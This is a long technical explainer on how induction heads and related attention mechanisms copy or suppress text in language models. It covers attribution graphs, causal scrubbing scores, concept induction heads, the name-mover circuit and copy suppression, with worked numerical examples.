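In the worked example of an induction head, the gradient badly underestimates how much the attention changes with the score. The head's score for "ley" was 6, and it gave "ley" 97.3% of its attention. If the score fell to 0, the attention would fall to 8.1%, a loss of 89 percentage points. The gradient of a softmax attention weight A with respect to its own score is A × (1 − A), which is about 0.027 here. Multiplying this by 6 predicts a loss of only 16 points. The same calculation starting from a score of 0 predicts a gain of 45 points when the score rises to 6.

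The method is thus most likely to miss heads that put almost all their attention on one token, as good induction heads do. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two values improves the estimate but requires more runs. A researcher can also use the estimates to choose candidates and then measure their effects by actual patching, provided the list is long enough to include heads whose effects the gradient underestimates.

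Another solution is to make the computation linear, since gradients are exact for a linear function. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a way to do this for a given input, so that finding a circuit takes only one forward and one backward pass.

### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that an MLP matters, but not which of its computations matter. An attribution graph divides MLPs into smaller parts. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in March 2025 with *Circuit Tracing*, which studied an 18-layer language model.

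The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. *Circuit Tracing* used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

A transcoder never imitates an MLP perfectly, so for each prompt researchers record the difference between the two outputs and add it back as an error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt, so that everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt.

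The graph's nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and candidate next tokens. In the notation of *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source feature's activation and w(s → t) is its linear influence on the target. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks this influence into three factors, which are the vector the source feature writes, the frozen path between the two features, and the vector the target feature uses to read the residual stream.

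Suppose a feature for "completing a surname" has an input of 3.0. A feature for titles such as "Mrs." has an activation of 2.0 and an influence of 0.7, so its edge is 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4. The token "Zel" adds 0.9, an error node adds 0.5, and small edges add the remaining 0.2. The researcher can trace the title feature further back, but not the error node, because nothing in the graph explains the transcoder's mistakes. So about a sixth of the surname feature's input is unexplained.

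The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. A simple way is to convert the edges entering each node into shares of its input, multiply the shares along each path to the output to get the path's weight, and add up the weights of all paths through each node. If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the logit of "drick", that path has a weight of 20%. Researchers can then remove nodes with small totals. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features.

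The error terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. A better test is to change a feature and check whether the original model's prediction changes as the graph implies. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* makes these graphs and can run such interventions.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work, reports that only about 25% of prompts yielded satisfying insight. The figure is rough because it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying, but it suggests that not every token with a large gain will produce a clear graph.

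### Explaining where attention goes

The original graphs leave out part of the copying mechanism. On "Mr. Zeldrick smiled. Mrs. Zel", a graph can contain a strong edge from the first "drick" to the logit of "drick", passing through head A. But head A's attention is frozen, so the graph can't show why the head attended to that token. The previous-token head acts through the keys, so freezing the attention removes its role in the circuit.

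*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents an attribution graph for the token "Wait", which a reasoning model often writes when it goes back to check its work. Features that the model gained when it learned to reason contributed the most. Earlier tokens of the same kind also contributed, which the paper describes as consistent with induction. The graph's edges fit that account, but they would look much the same if another kind of head attended to those tokens.

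Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover this step. Queries and keys are both sums over features, so an attention score splits into pairs:

score(i, j) = sum over features a at i and b at j of a's activation × b's activation × strength of the pair

The strength depends on the two features' vectors and the head's query and key matrices. In an induction head, the largest term should pair the current position's feature for "this token is Zel" with the earlier position's feature for "the previous token was Zel". If each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs, so these sums also need pruning.

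A large term alone doesn't explain why the head attends to "drick", because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A pair that adds 3 to every position's score doesn't change the attention. Researchers therefore need to compare the terms for "drick" with those for another position the head could have attended to.

Researchers have also looked for this kind of explanation without building a full graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, and attention is high when the query and the key align in one of them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes an attention head's computation as a set of rules. In each rule, a feature at an earlier position and a feature at the current position together make an output feature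 more or less likely. These rules resemble skip-trigrams, with features in place of tokens.

### Larger models and automatic tracing

Most public attribution graphs come from fairly small models. Anthropic demonstrated its open-source tools on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used Gemma-3-4b-it, which has about 4 billion weights and accepts images. The researchers had to train new transcoders for that model, and human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph.

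Memory also limits the length of the text. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Prompts that short cannot be used to trace a surname copied from several pages earlier.

*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the work by tracing a circuit, grouping components that play similar roles, and describing each group in words. It uses the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features and changes only the backward pass, so there is no auxiliary network to train and no transcoder error to account for. It keeps neurons whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the output. A fluent description of a group can still be wrong, so a researcher would have to test it by ablation or patching.

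AI models now carry out some of this research. Adler and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote their experimental code, ran many of the experiments, drafted preliminary analyses and suggested follow-ups. The researchers chose the research questions, designed the experiments and interpreted the results.

### From a component to the tokens it helps

A researcher can also start with a component, remove it, run the model over a lot of text, and look for the tokens whose loss rises most. The 2022 list of open problems suggests doing this one head at a time to find important heads that don't do induction.

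Choosing heads that behave unusually on average can miss half a circuit. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by their distance from the mean field. Three induction heads were in the top twenty, but the previous-token heads that provide their input were near the bottom. A previous-token head always attends one position back, so on average its output follows simple bigram statistics, which the mean field already includes.

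Which heads stand out also depends on the text. When Adler and colleagues measured each occurrence separately, induction heads were in the bottom third on ordinary text because it seldom contains the exact repeats they respond to. When the text repeated, four of them showed the largest increases of any heads in the model. A researcher who started from well-predicted repeats would find these heads much sooner than one who surveyed average text.

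The same study includes an example of working from a component to tokens. Five early heads in GPT-2 Small, including the three that attend mainly to the start marker, write information about position. Adler and colleagues identified 20 directions in the residual stream that hold most of this information and removed only these directions from the five heads' outputs.

The average loss rose by 0.0117 nats. Removing the same directions from other heads in that part of the model raised it by 0.0003, and removing 20 random directions from the five heads raised it by 0.0011. The damage therefore depended on both the heads and the directions. It fell unevenly on different kinds of token:

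| Token to predict | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Inside a number | +0.028 |
| Start of a word | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Later piece of a word | −0.006 |

The damage to number tokens was about 2.4 times the average by these figures, although the paper's text gives 2.6. Adler and colleagues conclude that the heads help the model continue sequences, including numerical ones. That would fit numbered lists, where the model has to follow "2." with "3.", but number tokens also include prices, years and football scores, which often don't continue any sequence. Measuring the damage separately for each of these groups would test the explanation.

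The effect is also small, since a rise of 0.028 nats means the probability of the correct token fell by less than 3%. Self-repair may hide part of the heads' role, and the experiment did not remove the position information that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream at the start. The loss still rose, so later layers could not fully replace what the five heads had supplied.

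## Testing whether the explanation accounts for the low loss

Ablation can show that an induction head matters for predicting copied tokens. Researchers usually also want to claim that the head works as described and that the described mechanism accounts for most of the reduction in loss. The ablation doesn't establish either claim. Removing a head may raise the loss sharply even if the head finds the token to copy by a method nobody has thought of. A head may also do induction exactly as described on some tokens but reduce the loss mostly in some other way.

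### Loss recovered

To test a description, researchers disable everything it leaves out and measure how much of the component's effect survives:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − test loss) ÷ (ablated loss − full loss)

The full loss is the intact model's loss, and the ablated loss is the model's loss without the component. The test loss is the model's loss when the component receives only the information included in the explanation.

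Suppose the full loss is 0.160 and the ablated loss is 0.213. A test loss of 0.170 then gives a score of 81%. The score can exceed 100% or be negative, because the test loss can fall outside the range between the other two. A test loss of 0.155 gives 109%, which can happen if the disabled parts were making these predictions worse. A test loss of 0.220 gives −13%, which can happen if the altered head strongly copies the wrong token, since that raises the loss more than not copying at all.

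The score also differs from the share of the gain over baseline that the explanation covers. Suppose the baseline is a bigram model with a loss of 0.400 on the same tokens. The intact model's gain would be 0.240, and the component would account for 0.053 of it, or 22%. Even a perfect explanation of that component would leave the other 78% unexplained.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a systematic way to run this test. Any explanation of a model implies that some internal values could change without affecting the predictions. If a head's only role is to record that the preceding token was "Zel", the researcher should be able to replace its output with the output it produces in any other passage where the preceding token is "Zel". If a head isn't part of the explanation, the replacement can come from any passage.

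The researcher works backwards from the model's output and makes every replacement that the explanation allows in a single run. If the explanation is right, the average loss should barely change. This gives one score for the whole explanation, whereas testing each part separately would not show whether the parts together are enough to account for the low loss.

The test replaces values with ones from real passages rather than with zeros or averages. Redwood Research argues that calling a component unimportant means claiming that its output carries no relevant information about the current passage. The model may still depend on that output having a typical value.

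### The standard account recovers 35%

The researchers applied the method to a two-layer model without MLPs, with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads in the second layer from where they attended in the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". They found a previous-token head in the first layer the same way, using a short piece of web text. They then measured the loss on web text, counting only positions whose current token was on their list of tokens after which copying usually helps.

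The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these positions. When the two induction heads received a different passage while the rest of the model read the right one, the loss rose to 0.213, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 0.85 to 0.81. The heads therefore contribute to the low loss, and an explanation has to account for the difference of 0.053.

The standard account of induction makes a claim about each of the head's three inputs:

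- The query comes only from the embedding of the current token.
- The key comes only from the previous-token head, which always attends one position back.
- The value comes only from the embedding of the token that the induction head attends to.

Everything else that normally feeds into the queries, keys and values came from the other passage. Restricting only the queries recovered 51% of the loss, only the keys 79%, and only the values 90%. Restricting all three together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, closer to the ablated model's loss than to the intact model's.

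The low score didn't surprise people who knew the circuit well. The researchers asked some of the people who worked on the 2022 paper on induction heads to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly in the right range.

### Five refinements

The researchers then let more information through, one kind at a time.

Many first-layer heads partly attend to the current position, which changes a token's vector in a predictable way before the induction head reads it. The first refinement let all the first-layer heads contribute through their usual attention to the current and previous positions. Their attention weights still came from the other passage, so they didn't depend on the actual text. This version recovered 62%.

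The second refinement let the queries and keys use the last three tokens. The model split "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so two tokens match before "ley". The score rose to 76%.

Three first-layer heads often attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, wherever those copies are. Each copy has the same embedding, so the output is nearly the same as if the head had attended only to the current position. But the copies are in different places in every passage, so with attention weights borrowed from another passage, such a head might give only 0.3 of its attention to matching tokens. The third refinement let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally, and the score reached 91%.

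The researchers nevertheless preferred their fourth version, which recovered 86%. The 91% version doesn't limit what four of the heads do, so it would score well even if they did something quite unlike induction. In the extreme case, an explanation that lets every component run normally always recovers 100% but explains nothing. The fourth version restricts the previous-token head again and replaces the other three heads' outputs with what they would produce if they attended only to the current token, so it makes a definite claim that could have failed.

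The last refinement accounted for some exceptions in the previous-token head's behavior. In "I've", the curly apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head at "ve" skips them and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers classified positions as typical or atypical. For each position, they took the head's attention from another passage in which that position was of the same type. This raised the score to 89%, though they described the rule as clearly somewhat wrong, since it treats different exceptions as equivalent.

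| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Usual attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three heads attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

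In every row, multiplying the three separate scores gives the combined score to within 1.5 percentage points, so explaining the 35% doesn't require a hidden interaction between queries, keys and values. Most of the shortfall comes from the queries, which depend on much more than the current token's embedding.

### Idealised attention recovers more

Adam Scherlis's replication note, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, looks more favourable to the standard account. Scherlis also studied two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from ablating that head.

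Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99% of the difference. Scherlis made the induction head follow a simple rule, attending to the first token of the text and to any token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. This recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens added another 10%.

These figures and the 35% measure different things. Scherlis tested where the heads attend, using a rule to set the induction head's attention and leaving the head to copy as usual. Causal scrubbing tested which information the head uses to decide where to attend. If a query drew on several first-layer heads but still led the induction head to the right "drick", an idealised attention pattern would be almost perfect, but an explanation that restricted the query to the embedding would fail.

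The 99% is a share of the previous-token head's own effect, measured while every other first-layer head worked normally. The 79% for keys is lower partly because that test also removed what the embedding and the other first-layer heads contribute to the keys. The models may also have differed, since Scherlis often found one induction head per model and the scrubbed model had two.

The results suggest that induction heads in two-layer models attend roughly where the standard account implies, but that they use more information than the account includes to determine where to attend.

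### The choice of tokens and replacements

One objection is that the researchers tested their explanation on favourable tokens, and the score does fall when they include every token. They reply that the explanation covers only the chosen positions. The sample also includes positions where copying would have been wrong. The researchers guessed that other reasonable lists would give similar results.

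Every experiment took a passage's replacement values from the same partner text. This made the versions easier to compare, but other partners would give somewhat different scores.

The type of replacement can matter much more. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely" about the same neurons. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm on GPT-2's choice between two people's names. The algorithm removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. With the same threshold, it kept an average of 353 connections when the replacement values came from other prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros.

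Percentages from different studies may use different zero points. Redwood Research also studied a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. In that study, 0% was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers, which is very easy to beat. The most detailed explanation recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and always predicting that probability would have given a loss of only 0.57. The induction experiment used a much stricter zero point, the loss of the model without its induction heads, so its 76% is better than the 72% by more than the four-point difference suggests.

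### Errors that cancel in an average

Loss recovered compares two averages, so an explanation can be wrong about individual tokens and still get a perfect score. The experiments in *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* used small artificial programs whose workings the researchers knew exactly.

Causal scrubbing did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders as explanations. The correct order gave a loss of 0, and the loss rose with the number of wrong steps. Shuffling the answers gave a loss of 68.2.

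Comparing average loss failed to expose a false explanation of a program that received two bits and had to report whether they differed. The program always returned the first bit, so it was right half the time. The false explanation was that it returned the second bit. If that were true, the first bit wouldn't affect the output, so the test allowed the researcher to replace it with a random bit. This made the output random, but it was still right half the time, so the average loss didn't change and the false explanation recovered 100% of the loss.

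The same thing happened with a program that was better than chance. It added several numbers, the last always 1 or −1, and then wrongly added 2. The false explanation left out the last number. Replacing that number reduced the error from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases, raised it to 4 in another quarter and left it unchanged in the rest, so the average error was still 2.

Both programs made many errors, so the replacements could correct some answers while spoiling others. Language models also make many errors, because nobody can predict every token. If a replacement removed errors like " Mrs Potter" as often as it spoiled correct copies, neither change would show in the average.

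Comparing losses token by token exposes this kind of cancellation, and some Redwood researchers later began looking at individual samples. A stricter test would compare the two models' full probability distributions. A defender of causal scrubbing replied to the critique that this would penalise an explanation for leaving out random interference inside the model, even when the interference doesn't affect average performance. Another suggestion was to have an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the explanation allows. This would catch cancelling errors, but the worst case may reveal less about how wrong an explanation is.

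Redwood Research had already described related weaknesses. A head that suppresses copying makes predictions worse only where copying is right. On such text, an explanation that leaves out this head can score too high, which can hide another omission. The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test text. If every passage contained just one surname, the method couldn't tell a head that finds what followed "Zel" from a head that finds the ending of any surname.

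### What counts as a good score

Even without these problems, it's unclear how good a score of 50% is. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote that he didn't really know what such numbers meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but at lower scores he couldn't tell whether an explanation was missing minor details or was too incomplete to be useful.

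He proposed judging explanations by what people can use them to do, such as construct inputs on which the model fails or distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same answer. The standard account of induction passes a modest version of this test. It implies that a model will wrongly predict the old continuation when a repeated phrase ends differently, which is easy to check on new text.

One of the authors went further in a later review, writing that the low scores had persuaded the team to abandon interpretability research and doubting that anyone will find very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models. Other researchers disagreed about what the scores implied. One worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit. Another had used his own version of the method to check a published explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and found that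 the explanation held up quite well.

Mechanistic interpretability still has no agreed standard for evaluating explanations. Barez and colleagues list evaluation among the field's open problems and propose a framework with five dimensions instead of a single score.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Much recent work tests whether a circuit is faithful. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines a circuit as faithful if the model's behaviour on a task stays the same when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. As a circuit grows, its faithfulness rises quickly from 0 towards 1, but it reaches 1 only after researchers add many connections that matter less. The scores for induction rose similarly as the researchers let more information through.

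A highly faithful circuit may not be the only one. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for GPT-2's choice between two names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random sets of those sizes.

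Twenty searches with this penalty found circuits that shared only 11 connections, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, the circuits still shared only 20. Removing any one of three seemingly central connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful and have causal effects, but that none should count as *the* mechanism.

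This finding bears less directly on explanations of loss, because the loss depends on the probabilities of all tokens. To choose the right name, a circuit only has to give it a higher probability than the wrong one, which many circuits could do. When Chen and colleagues had another search method match the full model's whole distribution, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their combined connections, compared with 6% when the search aimed only at the right answer. They suggest that the extra shared connections maintain the model's general output and have little to do with choosing names. But an explanation of low loss has to account for the general output too.

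Circuits that look different can also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied exact copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They built five sets of prompts, four using tokens from different frequency ranges and one using a mix. They ran three searches for each model and prompt set, which gave 75 circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found larger circuits for rarer tokens. This doesn't necessarily mean that rare words have a special mechanism, because connections found only with one range of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same tests found a difference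 between the two behaviors, so they can detect separate mechanisms.

Many studies select individual connections for a circuit but then test it with every outgoing connection of the components involved. One study found that this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high published score may therefore reflect the accuracy of a much larger part of the model than the diagram shows.

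In other cases, a model seems to use several mechanisms for what looks like one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in features such as wording or subject matter. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. The copying study's circuits may have transferred so much better because that study changed only how common the tokens were.

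A researcher who has explained copying in repeated surnames should test the same circuit on repeated code or case names before extending the explanation to them. Searching for a new circuit in each kind of text would show less, because the searches could find different circuits even if the model copied the same way every time.

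## Other mechanisms that copy text or hold copying back

An induction head needs an earlier match for the current token. Language models can also repeat a word in another language, predict the right name after a token that gives no clue to it, and avoid a repetition that the text has made likely. Other attention heads produce much of this behavior, and looking at the loss alone isn't enough to distinguish them from induction heads.

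### Copying a word as a unit

Olsson and colleagues found an early hint of other copying mechanisms in their 40-layer model. One head helped the model translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in an earlier sentence whose translation should come next. The head didn't always raise the logit of that translation directly. They guessed that later layers process its output further, which would help explain its low copying score.

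Feucht and colleagues call heads that copy whole words concept induction heads. Their account has three steps:

1. By the last token of a word, the model has gathered information about the whole word at that position.
2. Just before the word's next appearance, a concept induction head attends to that last token.
3. The head copies a representation of the word, which the rest of the model turns into tokens.

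To find these heads, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens led to a name of several tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the name's first token. In a second prompt, they replaced everything before the repeat with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then ran the second prompt with one head's output taken from the first, at the position just before the repeated name. The head's score is

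concept copying score = average of (P(second token of the name) with the patch − without it)

For "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", they patched the head just before "w" and measured the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that copies one token at a time would promote only "w" there. The score for those heads uses random tokens in place of the name:

token copying score = average of (P(first random token) with the patch − without it)

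Patching some heads also raised the probability of the second random token, but the largest increases were at most a third the size of those for names. The heads with high concept scores therefore don't just copy any run of tokens.

The concept scores are tiny. The top head in the Llama-2-7b model scored 0.0011, meaning that patching it raised the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. This was about ten times the next head's score. Scores this small can be used to rank heads, but ablation gives better evidence that the heads matter.

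For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words, followed by a second list that stopped before its last entry. Depending on the task, the second list repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over ordinary text. Llama-2-7b showed the clearest separation:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
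|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because each group of heads can do that task without the other. A researcher who tested only English words might conclude that neither group mattered.

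The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also made it worse at copying nonsense, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b also made it worse at translation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest the two kinds of head may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on far less text.

Removing 32 token heads made Llama-2-7b paraphrase a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. The model changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form, while the other models' versions were wrong. These are single examples. The researchers chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether.

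A patching experiment gives stronger evidence that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads.

A prompt can separate the two kinds of copying by giving the word in another language the first time it appears. An induction head that matches exact tokens then has no match in the context, but a concept head can still help predict the word.

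### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 Small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An induction head would instead promote "the", because "the" followed the current token, "to", earlier in "went to the store".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the model's method by path patching backwards from the logits. It works as follows:

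1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both write information about the position of the first "John".
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information.
3. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to both mentions of "John".
4. The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

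The induction heads therefore help locate a name that the model should not predict. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the heads' output comes to be used this way.

Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The name movers placed an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

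The inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name's position and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The results roughly followed

logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In this formula, position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. Name takes the same values, or 0 if the signal comes from an unrelated name. With the original name and a reversed position, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher probability. Position has more than twice the effect of name. Adding text before both names made almost no difference, so the position signal probably depends on the distance between the two mentions.

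This account implies that the model should make more errors when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence repeating the correct name, as in "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The model preferred "John" in 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" in 0.4% of prompts, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

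This prompt also distinguishes the mechanism from plain induction, because "Mary was tired" doesn't contain "to" and so shouldn't change what an induction head finds at the final token.

The circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers ablated all the other heads. But it isn't complete. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently, the gap between the two logit differences reached 3.09.

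The same heads are active on repeated random tokens, where there are no names to choose between. Wang and colleagues repeated sequences of 100 random tokens and measured where each head attended. Two of the duplicate-token heads were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Two of the induction heads were among the five heads that attended most to the token after that copy, and both raised the logit of the correct next token.

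Most of the name-mover heads also affected the correct token's logit. A researcher looking only for heads that help predict repeated random tokens could therefore mistake a name mover for an induction head. Checking how each head finds its token, for example with the prefix-matching score, reduces this risk.

### Lowering the logit of a likely copy

Two heads in the name circuit, called negative name movers, attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, head 10.7, on ordinary web text.

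They found that it mostly does one job, which they call copy suppression. Their example is "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. At "and", the head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of every other token, including "war".

Suppose the earlier components give "love" a probability of 0.5 and "war" 0.3. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, "love" falls to 0.12 and "war" rises to 0.53. The loss on "war" falls from 1.20 to 0.64 nats. But if "love" does come next, the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.13 nats. With these numbers, the head lowers the average loss only if "love" comes next less than about 28% of the time, in which case the earlier components were overconfident in giving it 0.5.

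McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test this search. For each token in the vocabulary, they built a query from its unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys for every token. The token's own key scored highest for 95.72% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the current token's embedding, so the head doesn't simply look for earlier copies of the current token. They also calculated how attending to each token changes the logits. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

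The head behaves similarly on real text. The researchers ranked tokens by the effect of ablating it, and the top 5% accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In a sample from this group, 80% met their conditions for copy suppression. In one passage, which began "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head helped the model predict "passwords" by making "Adobe" less likely.

To measure how much of the head this explains, they disabled everything else it does. The head could use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and each could only lower its own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical:

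share explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head ÷ divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

Restricting both the head's attention and its output kept 76.9% of its effect, and 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the predictions most. The measure compares whole distributions on each passage, so errors can't cancel as they can in an average loss. Restricting only the attention kept 95.2% of the effect and restricting only the output kept 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in the head's output.

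The test is lenient in that it doesn't restrict how much attention the head gives the selected tokens. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts. When they restricted the head's queries to the model's predictions, they recovered less of the effect.

Some induction-like heads in larger models lower the logit of the token they find. Copy suppression may also explain these heads, though the detailed measurements come from GPT-2 Small. In the name task, the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated.

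Suppressing copies can also help a model give a remembered fact when the prompt contradicts it. According to *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproduction of three earlier studies, heads that favour the factual answer appear to work by suppressing copying in general. If so, they would lower any answer the model was about to copy from the prompt, whether or not it was false.

A search for copied tokens will miss these cases. "Passwords" hasn't appeared before, so no rule based on repeated pairs marks it. The head's measured contribution also depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. The head contributes a lot to the logit of "passwords" minus that of "Adobe", but probably little to "passwords" minus "names".

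To test for copy suppression, the researcher can ablate the head in two versions of the prompt, one with the earlier "Adobe" and one without it. The ablation should raise the loss on "passwords" much more when "Adobe" is there. Plain induction can't explain the prediction in either version, because there is no earlier "passwords" to copy.

### Choosing among several earlier continuations

A phrase that has appeared many times gives an induction head several places to attend. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row.

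One head attended mostly to the latest copy of the repeated text, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all the copies. A fourth spread its attention over the tokens around each match. When the researchers scrambled the third copy, the third and fourth heads almost stopped attending to it.

A harder test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, each presented three times in an order such as A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C. All three versions contain the same tokens, so a head that matches only the current token would find continuations in every version. Most of the heads attended more to the continuation from the matching version. One of them attended evenly across versions for the first three phrases and only then began to attend more to the matching one.

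Saanum and Schulz suggest that this head learns within the prompt, perhaps by using a prediction error. A simpler explanation is that the head matches several tokens, which would tell the versions apart without learning. The even attention at the start is weak evidence against this explanation, because at the first two phrases in the order above, the head has no earlier copy of the same version to attend to. Only the third phrase could show that the head had not yet learned. The study also describes attention in one model without ablating the heads, so it doesn't measure how much they affect the predictions.

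Even two-layer models have induction heads that match more than one token. Feucht and colleagues cite 2024 work by Akyürek and colleagues on n-gram heads, which generalise induction in this way.

Two short prompts can separate a longer match from a preference for early or late copies:

red | Zel | drick | . | blue | Zel | ford | . | red | Zel

red | Zel | drick | . | blue | Zel | ford | . | blue | Zel

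| What the head does | After "red Zel" | After "blue Zel" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches one token, attends equally | Both endings | Both endings |
| Matches one token, prefers the first copy | "drick" | "drick" |
| Matches one token, prefers the latest copy | "ford" | "ford" |
| Matches two tokens | "drick" | "ford" |

Only the two-token match gives a different prediction when the colour changes. The researcher should also swap the order of the first two phrases and try other words, in case the model already associates "red" with "drick".

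### Repetition loops

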